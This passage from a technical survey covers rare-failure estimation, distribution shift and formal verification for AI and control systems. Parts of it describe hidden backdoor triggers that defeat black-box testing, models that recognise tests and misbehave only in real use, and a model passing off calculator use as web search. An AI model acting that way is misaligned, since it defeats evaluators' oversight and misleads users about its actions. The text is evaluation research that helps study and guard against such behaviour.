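For simulated populations in which at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the average error was 2.6%. The reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the close agreement may be partly luck. The researchers also prove a bound on how far the estimate can exceed the true probability of reaching the region, but a safety evaluator would worry more about an estimate that is too low.

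The correction accounts for failures outside A only if they resemble failures in the labelled examples. When the researchers switched to another style of attack, they measured precision and recall again on examples of the new style and got an error of 2.93%. If attackers invent a style that nobody has labelled, the failures it causes count towards neither P(A) nor recall.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to a model's internal state just before it outputs its next token. On small models, they estimate how often a random prompt makes a particular token the most likely next token. Importance sampling over prompts often found no such prompt and returned an estimate of zero. Splitting largely avoided these zero estimates. However, it draws from a distribution fitted to the model's usual internal states, and its theoretical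 guarantee holds only as far as that distribution is accurate.

The best method depended on how the researchers scored errors. Splitting was better, or nearly tied, when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could beat it. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model may prefer to overestimate.

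### Searching for failure-prone inputs

Some rare failures are concentrated in a few inputs that are not extreme. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. One problem was to find how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. The fraction of blue balls was 2/7 in 82% of the cases where the model gpt-oss-20b failed. A tester who tried only the largest and smallest fractions might have missed this pattern.

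Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to find names and numbers that make failures more likely. The method starts by choosing every name and number with equal probability. After each batch of tests, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures. Importance weights then correct for this uneven sampling to estimate the failure rate when all values are equally likely. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer answers than uniform sampling for the same precision.

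The estimates also showed differences between models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed in 0.025% of cases and Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 0.061%.

The program changes its probabilities only when a batch contains a failure. With a failure rate of one in 100,000, 99% of batches of 1,000 tests contain none at first. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures to support an estimate, so their results don't show how the method performs on the rarest failures. They always draw some tests evenly from all values so that the program can still find failures its probabilities don't yet reflect, though these tests find them no faster than even sampling would.

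### A proven lower bound

Most of these methods give estimates that can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt.

Nazeri and colleagues treat all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. A program searches for partial answers that a judge labels harmful and adds up their probabilities. They assume that an answer stays harmful however it continues, so each partial answer counts in full. Failures the program has not found could only increase the sum, so it is never above the true probability. This holds with certainty, not just at 95% confidence, though "harmful" means whatever the judge labels harmful.

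When the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank, one setting gave a lower bound of 1.3 in a million on the probability of a harmful answer. The model is therefore not perfectly safe on this prompt, although plain sampling with the same amount of computation found no harmful answer.

Plain sampling gave an upper bound of 10%. Across all the experiments, the upper bounds ranged from about 4% to 28%, largely because the computing budget allowed so few answers. One bound of 26% corresponds to just 12 answers with no failures.

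In principle, the program could also use the tree to compute an upper bound on the probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of complete answers that the judge labels harmless and subtracting the total from 1. But a 100-token answer in which each token has a probability of 90% has a total probability of only about 0.003%. The program would have to examine tens of thousands of such answers to account for most of the probability, and far more to show that failures are rare.

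Plain sampling needs no search signal, so it counts unexpected kinds of failure as readily as expected ones, provided the judge recognises them. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on a given prompt at most once in 100,000 answers, an evaluator needs about 300,000 answers from the real model with no failures. To make the same claim about the failure rate in real use, the evaluator must draw a new prompt from that use for each answer.

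## When use differs from the test

To bound a model's failure rate in use, an evaluator needs prompts drawn from that use, but usually has to test before it begins. By the time people rely on the system, the mix of inputs, the correct response to some of them, or the system itself may have changed.

### Three kinds of change

Reweighting handles a new mix of inputs as long as the tests reached all of them. Suppose drivers switch the brakes on only at gaps spread evenly between 50 and 55 m. The evaluators can keep their 1,000 clean tests and recalculate the importance weights, which rise from 16 to 160 in that range. But only about six tests fall there, and with 95% confidence, six clean tests put the failure rate at no more than 39%, while the true rate is 10%. The same method works for any mix of gaps between 20 and 100 m, though the bound may be just as loose.

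The method can't limit the possible failure rate beyond 100 m, because the evaluators ran no tests there. If the makers extend the operating domain and motorway drivers use the brakes at gaps spread evenly between 60 and 120 m, a third of that use is beyond 100 m. About 50 clean tests cover the other two-thirds and bound the failure rate in that part at 5.8%. For the untested third, the evaluators have to allow for the brakes failing every time, so their bound on the overall failure rate is 2/3 × 5.8% + 1/3, or 37%.

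The correct response can change while the inputs stay the same. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) calls this Y|X shift, where X is the input and Y the correct response, and notes that earlier theory dealt mostly with changes in X alone. For example, a regulator might decide that the brakes must leave 2 m between the cars. Evaluators who recorded margins can subtract 2 m from each one without running new tests, while those who recorded only passes would have to repeat the tests. With the margins assumed earlier (half the gap minus 4 m), the system now fails at every gap of 12 m or less.

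A change in the mix of inputs can also look like a change in the correct response if the description of the input leaves something out. For example, brakes may fail on a wet road at a gap where they passed on a dry one. If x includes only the gap, the same input now gives a different result, and evaluators cannot detect this by reweighting the dry tests. If x also includes the state of the road, winter is a mix with more wet roads, and evaluators can account for that if they have tested some.

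A system that uses tools is hard to test without changing it. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank screens customer-service agents, which are language models that can act on a customer's behalf. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the screening has caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But in the simulation, any tool that stores or changes something returns a made-up reply, so the screening doesn't test the real back-end systems, their delays or the lasting effects of each action. An agent could pass the screening and then send a payment twice because the real system is slow to confirm it.

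Adding a tool, removing a filter or letting the model remember earlier conversations can change the test results. Reweighting the old results can't correct for this, because it changes only how much each one counts.

### A bound with a term that nobody can observe

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how well a classifier will work on inputs unlike those it was trained on, such as a spam filter given to a new user. Their bound also applies to an evaluator who moves from tests to real use. Leaving out sampling error, it is

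error in use ≤ error in testing + ½d + λ.

Both d and λ depend on a family of classifiers that the evaluator chooses. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some set of inputs, and how often those inputs occur can differ between testing and use. The term d is twice the largest such difference across all pairs. The term λ is the lowest sum of error in testing and error in use that any single classifier in the family achieves.

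To prove the bound, let h be the classifier in question and h* the one with the lowest total error. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often in use than in testing, and in testing they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

For the brakes, take the rule "every gap is safe", which is wrong exactly when the system fails. Let the family contain every rule that calls gaps above some threshold safe and the rest unsafe. Two such rules disagree on the range between their thresholds. The range from 30 to 80 m contains all of real use but only 6.25% of the tests, so ½d is 93.75% and the bound is above 93% for a system that fails 1% of the time. A much smaller mismatch would also be too large for most purposes. If one of these ranges makes up 10% of use and 5% of the tests, the bound is at least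 5%, so it can't certify a failure rate of 0.1%.

Evaluators can estimate d without knowing any correct responses, by training another classifier to tell test inputs from real ones. The more accurate this classifier is, the larger the estimated distance. But the full theorem adds an allowance for sampling error that depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. With 10,000 inputs each from testing and use, a VC dimension of 10, and 95% confidence, the allowance is 57 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 60 million inputs from each.

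The more basic obstacle is λ. In the braking example, the best rule in the family classifies every gap as safe. It is wrong on 0.06% of the tests and 1% of real use, so λ is 1.06%, and nearly all of that is the failure rate the evaluators wanted to find. They could reduce λ to zero by choosing a richer family that includes a rule for the faulty band. But they could justify setting λ to zero only if they already knew the band existed, and a richer family can only increase d.

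Recent theory has improved the bound without removing λ. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that this term is unavoidable in the worst case and that nobody can generally estimate it without correct responses from use. Estimating the distance can also take an impractical amount of computation, even for simple families. Reweighting the training data to bring the two distributions closer can increase λ arbitrarily, and the person doing it would not see this happen.

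If training and use have the same distribution, the older bound is three times the lowest achievable error, because that error appears once as the training error and twice in λ. Stavropoulos chooses the predictor by a different criterion, which removes the training-error term and reduces the factor to two. Some algorithms in this field may return no predictor when the inputs in use look too different from those in training. When they do return one, its guarantee still includes λ.

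### A trigger that tests rarely reach

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, calculates how wrong an evaluator can be if she sees only a model's inputs and outputs. The paper considers a model that gives the same answers as a safe model except on a set of inputs called the trigger. An input falls in this set with probability ε in testing and δ in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that encountered little snow in testing and is now used in a snowy region.

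Let L be the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and other inputs, where loss measures harm from 0 to 1. (This L has nothing to do with the Lipschitz constant.) For any way of estimating the loss in use from m random tests, the expected error is at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

for either the safe model or the one with the trigger.

With ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.2, L = 1 and m = 1,000, the bound is about 0.045. There is a 90% chance that all 1,000 tests miss the trigger, in which case the evaluator has identical records for two models whose losses in use differ by 0.2. The distances from her estimate to the two true losses then add up to at least 0.2, so her average error across the two models is at least 0.1. Multiplying by the 90% chance gives an expected error of at least 0.09, so the constant in the formula could be twice as large. For a 95% chance of reaching the trigger, she would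 need about 30,000 of these tests, but only 14 tests drawn from real use.

An evaluator who chooses each test in response to earlier answers faces a much weaker limit:

(εL/4) · (1 − mε).

With the same numbers, that is about 0.00002. To prove it, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so that no strategy finds it faster than guessing. But a trigger scattered this way is, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so the result doesn't show that a skilled search must miss a trigger that is common in use.

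Srivastava uses cryptography to support that stronger claim. A trapdoor one-way function f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to the model is a pair (x, π), and the trigger is active when f(π) = x, which almost never happens for a random pair. In use, someone who holds the key constructs matching pairs, so every input activates the trigger. An evaluator with realistic computing power and no key can do little better than guess whether the model is safe.

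The argument also requires that she can't compute f in the easy direction. If she could, she would pick any π, calculate x and have a matching pair. This is a strong assumption, because anyone can do that calculation in ordinary public-key cryptography. The construction describes a saboteur who hides a trigger and later supplies the inputs for it better than it describes a change in what ordinary users ask. Srivastava acknowledges that the results concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models contain such triggers.

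### Models that recognise tests

If a model can distinguish tests from real use, the absence of any sign of a test can serve as a trigger, so nobody has to plant one. In Srivastava's formula, ε is then the share of tests that the model classifies as real use, and δ is the share of real use that it classifies correctly.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how well GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model than those in AISI's stress test, can make this distinction. They showed records of the model's work to a separate instance of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called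 solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came mostly from users trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, it reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. This search could miss cases where recognition affected its behaviour without appearing in its reasoning.

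If a model misbehaved whenever it saw no sign of a test but recognised 98.9% of tests, evaluators would soon catch it, because it would mistake about 11 tests in 1,000 for real use and misbehave in them. If it recognised every test, ε would be zero and (1 − ε)^m would equal 1 however large m is, so more tests would not help.

Most misbehaviour is less frequent, so even imperfect recognition of tests can greatly weaken the evidence from clean results. Suppose an unsafe model would fail 10% of tests if it mistook them for real use, but it recognises 99% of them and behaves well on those. It then fails only 0.1% of tests. Using Kaur's formula from earlier, and assuming that a safe model never fails, 1,000 clean tests provide 1.4 bits of evidence that a model is safe rather than unsafe in this way, compared with 152 bits if the unsafe model could not recognise tests. If it recognised every test,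 a clean record would be equally likely from a safe model and an unsafe one, and would provide no evidence.

Running a wider variety of tests may not help either. Kaur points out that if a model switches to a single policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that policy. Evaluators then can't treat ten sets of tests as independent evidence, because together they can't provide more evidence about the model than the policy itself does.

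Recognising a test can also make a model look worse, as may have happened with Astra in AISI's stress test. So an evaluator who knows only that a model recognised her test can't tell whether her result is too low or too high.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues build tests from real conversations to try to solve both the problem of models recognising tests and the problem of tests being unrepresentative of real use. They take a random conversation with the previous model, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer. Other models then grade the answers. The share showing a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave that way. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

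OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated deployment conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. They also tested predictions from difficult prompts that OpenAI had collected because earlier models misbehaved on them. On the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, little better than chance. This is direct evidence against using results on deliberately hard inputs to predict changes in ordinary use.

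The simulation's forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.4 was the only model for which the researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. For that model, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a statistical test planned in advance found no overall advantage. Many rates had hardly moved since GPT-5.2. Among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate for eight.

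The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. This kept users' requests the same as in real use, so any remaining error came from differences in the system. They could measure the effect of a new mix of requests by comparing this simulation with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations.

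Differences in the system caused most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was answer-generating software that differed from the version in use. They have since corrected this.

Tools are harder to reproduce. An unreleased model acting on live systems may cause the harm evaluators want to forecast, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' replies. They tested this on records of coding work by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated record mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original conversation, the code, examples of past replies and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

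According to OpenAI, the method can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing among a million simulated ones. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to cause failures and weighting the results to correct for this, but that can't reveal failures that depend on abilities or tools the old conversations never involved. Evaluators are in the same position with those failures as with gaps beyond 100 m.

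The main forecasts also leave out business accounts, access through OpenAI's programming interface and conversations with attached files. Outside evaluators can't see the private conversations. When the researchers used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Looking inside and watching afterwards

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can look for the trigger directly. A probe is a program that reads the model's internal state and reports whether the trigger is active. Suppose it reports a share α₁ of the inputs that activate the trigger and correctly ignores a share α₀ of the others. If it reports a share r of all inputs in use, the trigger's frequency in use is

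(r − (1 − α₀)) / (α₀ + α₁ − 1).

With α₁ = 80%, α₀ = 99% and r = 16.8%, the frequency is 20%.

Srivastava also claims that a certain number of samples is enough to estimate the loss in use with a probe, but the proof contains an error. The proof relies on a correction for the probe's mistakes that should give the true average loss on trigger inputs. In the example above, if trigger inputs always have a loss of 1 and other inputs a loss of 0, the correction gives 1.19, which is more than the maximum possible loss.

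The formula for the trigger's frequency is correct, but it needs inputs from real use and an accurate value for α₁. To measure α₁, the evaluator needs inputs she already knows activate the trigger. If she measures 80% on a trigger she planted herself, but the probe detects the model's real trigger only 40% of the time, she will estimate the real trigger's frequency at 10% when it is 20%.

Monitoring the system in use avoids the need to predict use from tests, but it finds failures only after they happen. The brake fault has a 95% chance of causing a collision within the first 299 approaches on the road. Monitors can also miss failures. If a monitor catches half of them, 299 approaches without an alarm rule out only failure rates above 2%, compared with 1% for a perfect monitor.

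Records that regulators collect are harder to interpret. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses California's reports of disengagements, when a self-driving car's automation is switched off during a test on public roads. Companies choose their own routes and conditions, so a low disengagement rate may only mean that a company tested on easy roads. Federal crash reports don't include the distance driven, and several reports can describe the same crash.

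One study that Lin and colleagues discuss covered 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo cars without a human driver. Even with that much driving, its comparison with human drivers depends on matching the places and conditions. Severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles.

### Restricting the claim

If evaluators can't show that a system is safe everywhere, they can make a narrower claim. Lin and colleagues argue that the domain is part of a safety claim, not a later qualification. For a statistical certificate, evaluators also have to state which patterns of use within that domain it covers.

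They can cover many patterns at once by limiting the importance weights. If no input is more than W times as common in use as in testing, then

failure rate in use ≤ W × failure rate in testing.

The 1,000 clean brake tests bound the failure rate in testing at 0.3%. For gaps spread evenly between 30 and 80 m, W is 16, so the bound is 4.8%. The evaluators could also cover every pattern of use between 20 and 100 m whose density never exceeds 0.04 per metre, twice the density of that even spread. W is then 32 and the bound is 9.6%. This claim would not cover the dense traffic with gaps between 50 and 55 m, which has a density of 0.2 per metre.

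The makers can enforce part of such a restriction. If the brakes don't switch on at gaps above 100 m, the evaluators need no evidence about the brakes' performance there. But the software can't control how drivers' gaps are distributed between 20 and 100 m, so someone has to check from time to time that W is still large enough.

A developer can restrict a claim about a language model to one version with particular tools and filters, and repeat the evaluation when any of them changes. Restricting the claim to certain kinds of request is harder, because the program that decides which requests to accept is itself a classifier and may accept, with high confidence, a kind of request that nobody tested.

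## Formal verification of whole input sets

Evaluators can sometimes prove a claim for every input in a stated set. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) frames the task as deciding whether any input in a domain D violates the specification. If a program can prove that none does, the evaluators have a worst-case certificate.

The program works from the system's formulas instead of its test results. Much of the research concerns neural networks made of ReLU neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

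### Bounding a small network by hand

Take a network with one input, x, two neurons, a and b, and one output, y:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

y = 0.5 + a − b.

The requirement is that y stays above zero for every x from 0 to 2.

Interval propagation carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network, one layer at a time. If x lies between 0 and 2, then a lies between 0 and 2, and b between 0 and 1. The lowest y combines the lowest a with the highest b, which gives 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. The highest is 0.5 + 2 − 0 = 2.5. Since the range from −0.5 to 2.5 includes zero, the requirement remains unproved.

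The same rule works for a neuron of any size. If its inputs lie between lᵢ and uᵢ, its weights are wᵢ and its constant is c, the total before the ReLU is at most

c + Σ wᵢuᵢ (positive weights) + Σ wᵢlᵢ (negative weights).

Swapping u and l gives the lowest total.

The bound of −0.5 is too low because interval propagation treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently, when in fact a is 0 only when x is 0, and b is 1 only when x is 2. Splitting the range reduces this error. For x from 0 to 1, b is always 0, so y lies between 0.5 and 1.5. For x from 1 to 2, a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0.5 and 2.5. Both lower bounds are above zero, which proves the requirement for the whole range.

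A program can also avoid the split by keeping the bounds as formulas in x. For x between 0 and 2, a equals x and b is at most x/2. So y is at least 0.5 + x − x/2 = 0.5 + x/2, which is never below 0.5.

Larger networks usually need both techniques, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly. Halving the range of each of 17 inputs gives 131,072 pieces, and halving each range again gives about 17 billion. The program can instead split on whether a neuron is on (passing its total through) or off (giving zero). Once it has fixed every neuron as on or off, the network is a linear function and easy to check exactly. But 20 neurons have about a million on-off patterns, and 400 have more than 10¹²⁰.

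Branch and bound avoids most of these pieces by splitting only those whose bounds are still too loose. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how current programs do this. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bounds like the one above. Another program, PyRAT, can split the inputs of small networks and splits the neurons of larger ones.

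This procedure would quickly find the fault in the invented braking system if the program had an exact model of the software. Suppose its bounds are tight and it tests the midpoint of each piece before splitting it. It can't certify the range from 10 to 100 m, so it tests 55 m, which passes, and splits the range there. It certifies the upper half and continues with the lower one. The next midpoints are 32.5, 43.75, 49.4 and 52.2 m, and the last is in the faulty band. A falsification program moves away from the fault because it uses only the margins at the gaps it has tried, whereas a valid lower bound for a range has to hold at every gap in it.

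### Collision avoidance and power grids

Some of the first networks that researchers verified, in 2017, were built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks advise the aircraft whether to turn. One requirement is that the network must never advise that there is no conflict across a range of situations in which another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

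Two years later, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied the idea to power grids in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. Their networks classify a grid's operating points as safe or unsafe, for example by whether the grid could survive losing a line. The networks are much faster than a full simulation, but an operator needs to know where they might be wrong.

They turned each network into an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable, r, per neuron. Let t be the neuron's total before the ReLU, z its output, and l and u the lowest and highest values that t can take, with l below zero and u above it. Four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

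z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, z ≤ u · r and z ≤ t − l · (1 − r).

The constraints force z to be 0 when r is 0 and to equal t when r is 1. An optimisation program can then find the smallest change to an operating point that alters its classification. If the program solves the problem exactly, no smaller change can alter the classification.

Connections between neurons made these problems slow to solve. For a grid with 162 buses, the network had 17 inputs and 400 neurons, and the program had not solved the problem after 50 minutes. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis then trained a version in which 80% of the weights were zero. This version still classified 99.7% of the test points correctly, and the program solved the same problem for it in 22 seconds.

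The proofs concern the network's labels, which can differ from the true state of the grid. On a 9-bus grid with every input scaled from 0 to 1, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis proved that the sparse network labels a point safe whenever no input exceeds 0.327. Dense sampling of the grid showed that all points are actually safe only when no input exceeds 0.317. The region covered by the proof therefore contains unsafe points that the network labels safe, even though the proof is correct.

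To find such errors, they compared changes in the network's answer with a conventional security calculation. They added 1,152 errors found near the training points to the training data and retrained the network. Its accuracy on unseen points rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

### Neural barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function h whose zero level encloses a set of states that the system can't leave. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, give three conditions for it. With the signs used earlier for invariant sets, they are:

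- h is zero or above at every starting state.
- h is negative at every unsafe state.
- Wherever h is zero, the motion of the system increases h.

The last condition is a strict version of Nagumo's. Because h must increase, the gradient can't be zero on the boundary, which rules out the misleading case h(x) = x³.

Engineers often can't find a suitable h by hand, so they train a neural network to serve as h and then verify it. One way to verify it is to give the conditions to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas and can prove that none exist. For example, Edwards and colleagues use a two-neuron network with the output tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 1.5. A solver can prove that this output is never negative when x ≥ 0, an infinite range.

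If h is a ReLU network, its zero level consists of flat pieces, one for each on-off pattern of the neurons that occurs there. At the edges where pieces meet, h has no gradient, so the usual formula for Nagumo's condition doesn't apply. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove that it is enough to check each piece with its own gradient. If w is the gradient of h on a piece and f(x) is the rate at which the state changes, the set is forward invariant exactly when

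w · f(x) ≥ 0 at every state x on the piece, for every piece.

Their program finds the pieces by tracing the boundary:

1. It picks an unsafe state where h is negative and a starting state where h is positive. It repeatedly halves the line between them, keeping the half on which h changes sign, until the two ends almost touch.
2. It uses interval propagation on the tiny box around those ends to work out which neurons are on or off. It tries both settings for any neuron that the bounds leave undecided, and keeps a pattern whose region contains a piece of the boundary.
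3. For each face of that region, it checks whether the boundary passes through to a neighbouring region. If it does, the program adds the neighbour and repeats the step from there until it finds no new regions.
4. On each piece, it looks for the lowest value of w · f(x). A negative value disproves the certificate.

For nonlinear systems, an optimisation program may miss the lowest value, so if it finds no violation, Ren and colleagues complete the proof with an SMT solver. They also check the starting and unsafe states at the boundary. If the starting states form a connected set that doesn't touch the boundary, and one of them is inside the boundary, then they all are.

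The program can find every piece of a connected constraint boundary because it has the formula for h, which an evaluator tracing the boundary with tests lacks. If the safe set has a hole, the edge of the hole is a separate surface, and the program needs another starting point to trace it.

Ren and colleagues compared their program with an exact method from 2023, which also has to check combinations of regions that meet. If ten regions meet at a point, there are 1,023 combinations, while the new method checks at most ten pieces. The table shows some of the results, with the earlier method's run time as a multiple of the new one's.

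| Dimensions of the system | Neurons in each layer of h | Earlier run time / new run time | Result of the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 6.2 | Verified |
| 2 | 128 | 0.97 | Undecided |
| 3 | 32 | 26 | Undecided |
| 3 | 96, 96 | – | Ran out of memory |
| 4 | 16 | 30 | Undecided |
| 4 | 24, 24 | – | Ran out of memory |
| 6 | 8, 8 | 13 | Undecided |
| 6 | 12, 12 | – | Ran out of memory |

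The new method proved or disproved all 24 certificates in the comparison. The earlier one verified five, all for the two-dimensional system. But the new method slows sharply as networks grow. On the four-dimensional system, it took 113 times as long when a single layer was increased from 32 to 48 neurons.

Engineers can limit the number of pieces when they train h. In *SEEV*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) add a training penalty when nearby parts of the boundary have different on-off patterns. One of their test systems, a spacecraft approaching another, has six state variables. For this system, with a weak penalty, a network with two layers of eight neurons had 2,753 boundary pieces, and one with two layers of 16 had 204,175. A penalty 50 times as strong reduced the larger network's count to 13,930.

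Their verifier also tries simple sufficient conditions before the exact ones. On an eight-dimensional system with four layers of 16 neurons, it took 22.4 seconds, while the 2023 method and two general-purpose solvers had not finished after three hours. On the spacecraft, with four layers of eight neurons, it took 60 seconds and the 2023 method took 299. Ren and colleagues tested their program on other systems and didn't compare it with this verifier, so the results don't show which is faster.

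### How large a network can be

The main comparison of verification programs is an annual competition. In 2025, seven programs completed it, on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 programs, with α,β-CROWN first again. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Each set has a total time limit of six hours, enough for, say, 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each.

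The 2026 problems still include the ACAS Xu networks. Others involve much larger image classifiers, including a 16-layer network and vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. But a typical image problem covers only a small neighbourhood of one picture. The program must prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every version of the picture in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. A proof for 100 pictures covers 100 such neighbourhoods and no pictures outside them.

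There is no single limit on the size of network that can be verified, because a program may verify a large network on a tiny set of inputs and fail on a small network when the set is large. The barrier certificates that Ren and colleagues checked had at most 192 neurons for a system with three dimensions and 24 for one with six, but each check had to cover a whole boundary. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

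### What a proof covers

A proof applies to one model, one set of inputs and one written requirement, and each can differ from what the evaluators care about.

The model usually differs from the running system at least in its arithmetic. Many verification algorithms assume exact numbers, while a computer rounds every result, so an output proved to be just above zero could come out just below it. In earlier competitions, a counterexample could break the problem's rules by a small tolerance and still count, so the judges could accept both one program's proof of a requirement and another's counterexample to it. The 2026 judges ran each counterexample in one fixed software environment. Those that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earned full points but no longer counted against another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases extremely close to the limit can still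 depend on the software. Evaluators can guard against this by proving that the margin stays larger than the rounding error.

The verifier may also contain a mistake. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* proposes having the verifier output a short certificate that a much simpler program can check with exact fractions. For example, to show that no x satisfies both x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2, the verifier can supply instructions to add x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2. The sum is 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so the two conditions can't both hold. Anyone can check the addition without trusting the verifier.

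A model can leave out something more important than rounding. If the engineers' model of the braking system has a single sensor that always tracks the car ahead, the program will correctly prove that the model never fails between 10 and 100 m, but the real car will still fail at 52.2 m.

Systems also meet inputs outside the set the proof covers. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues measured how one verified system performed when its starting conditions changed. The system was a neural network that drives a simulated car out of a valley. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car must build up speed by rolling back and forth. Other researchers had proved that the network scores above 90 points from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4 if the car starts at rest.

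Sinha and colleagues kept the same positions but gave the car a small random starting velocity, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.0001. In 50 million simulated runs, the controller missed the required score about once in every 62,500 runs (a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵), compared with a probability of zero on the set that the proof covers.

The proof remains true, but it covers almost none of the new runs, because a velocity drawn from a continuous distribution is almost never exactly zero. The controller still reached the required score in nearly all of the new runs. The evaluators could learn this only by sampling, because the proof would also hold for a controller that failed at every nonzero velocity.

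Their sampling method works in stages, like the splitting methods for language models, but it replaces the hard cut-off between stages with a gradual penalty and uses the gradient of the score to move towards failures. With the same number of simulations, its typical error on this problem was 31%, compared with 49% for plain sampling and 74% for ordinary splitting. Ordinary splitting did worse than plain sampling because the failures occupied a very irregular region.

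Sinha and colleagues argue that showing that some failure exists is trivial for a car in city traffic, and that the overall frequency of failures matters more. A verifier checking whether such a car can ever collide would probably find a case where another driver makes a collision unavoidable. To get a useful proof, the engineers would first have to specify which behaviour by other drivers the car must handle.

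### Why language models have no comparable proof

Researchers have not agreed on which inputs a proof about a general-purpose language model should cover. If there are 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Verifiers avoid listing inputs individually by working with ranges of numbers, which is possible here because a language model converts each token into numbers. But most points in such a range correspond to no text, and two wordings of the same request may lie far apart. Even with a proof for a small neighbourhood of one prompt, we would therefore know little about how the model handles the same request in other words.

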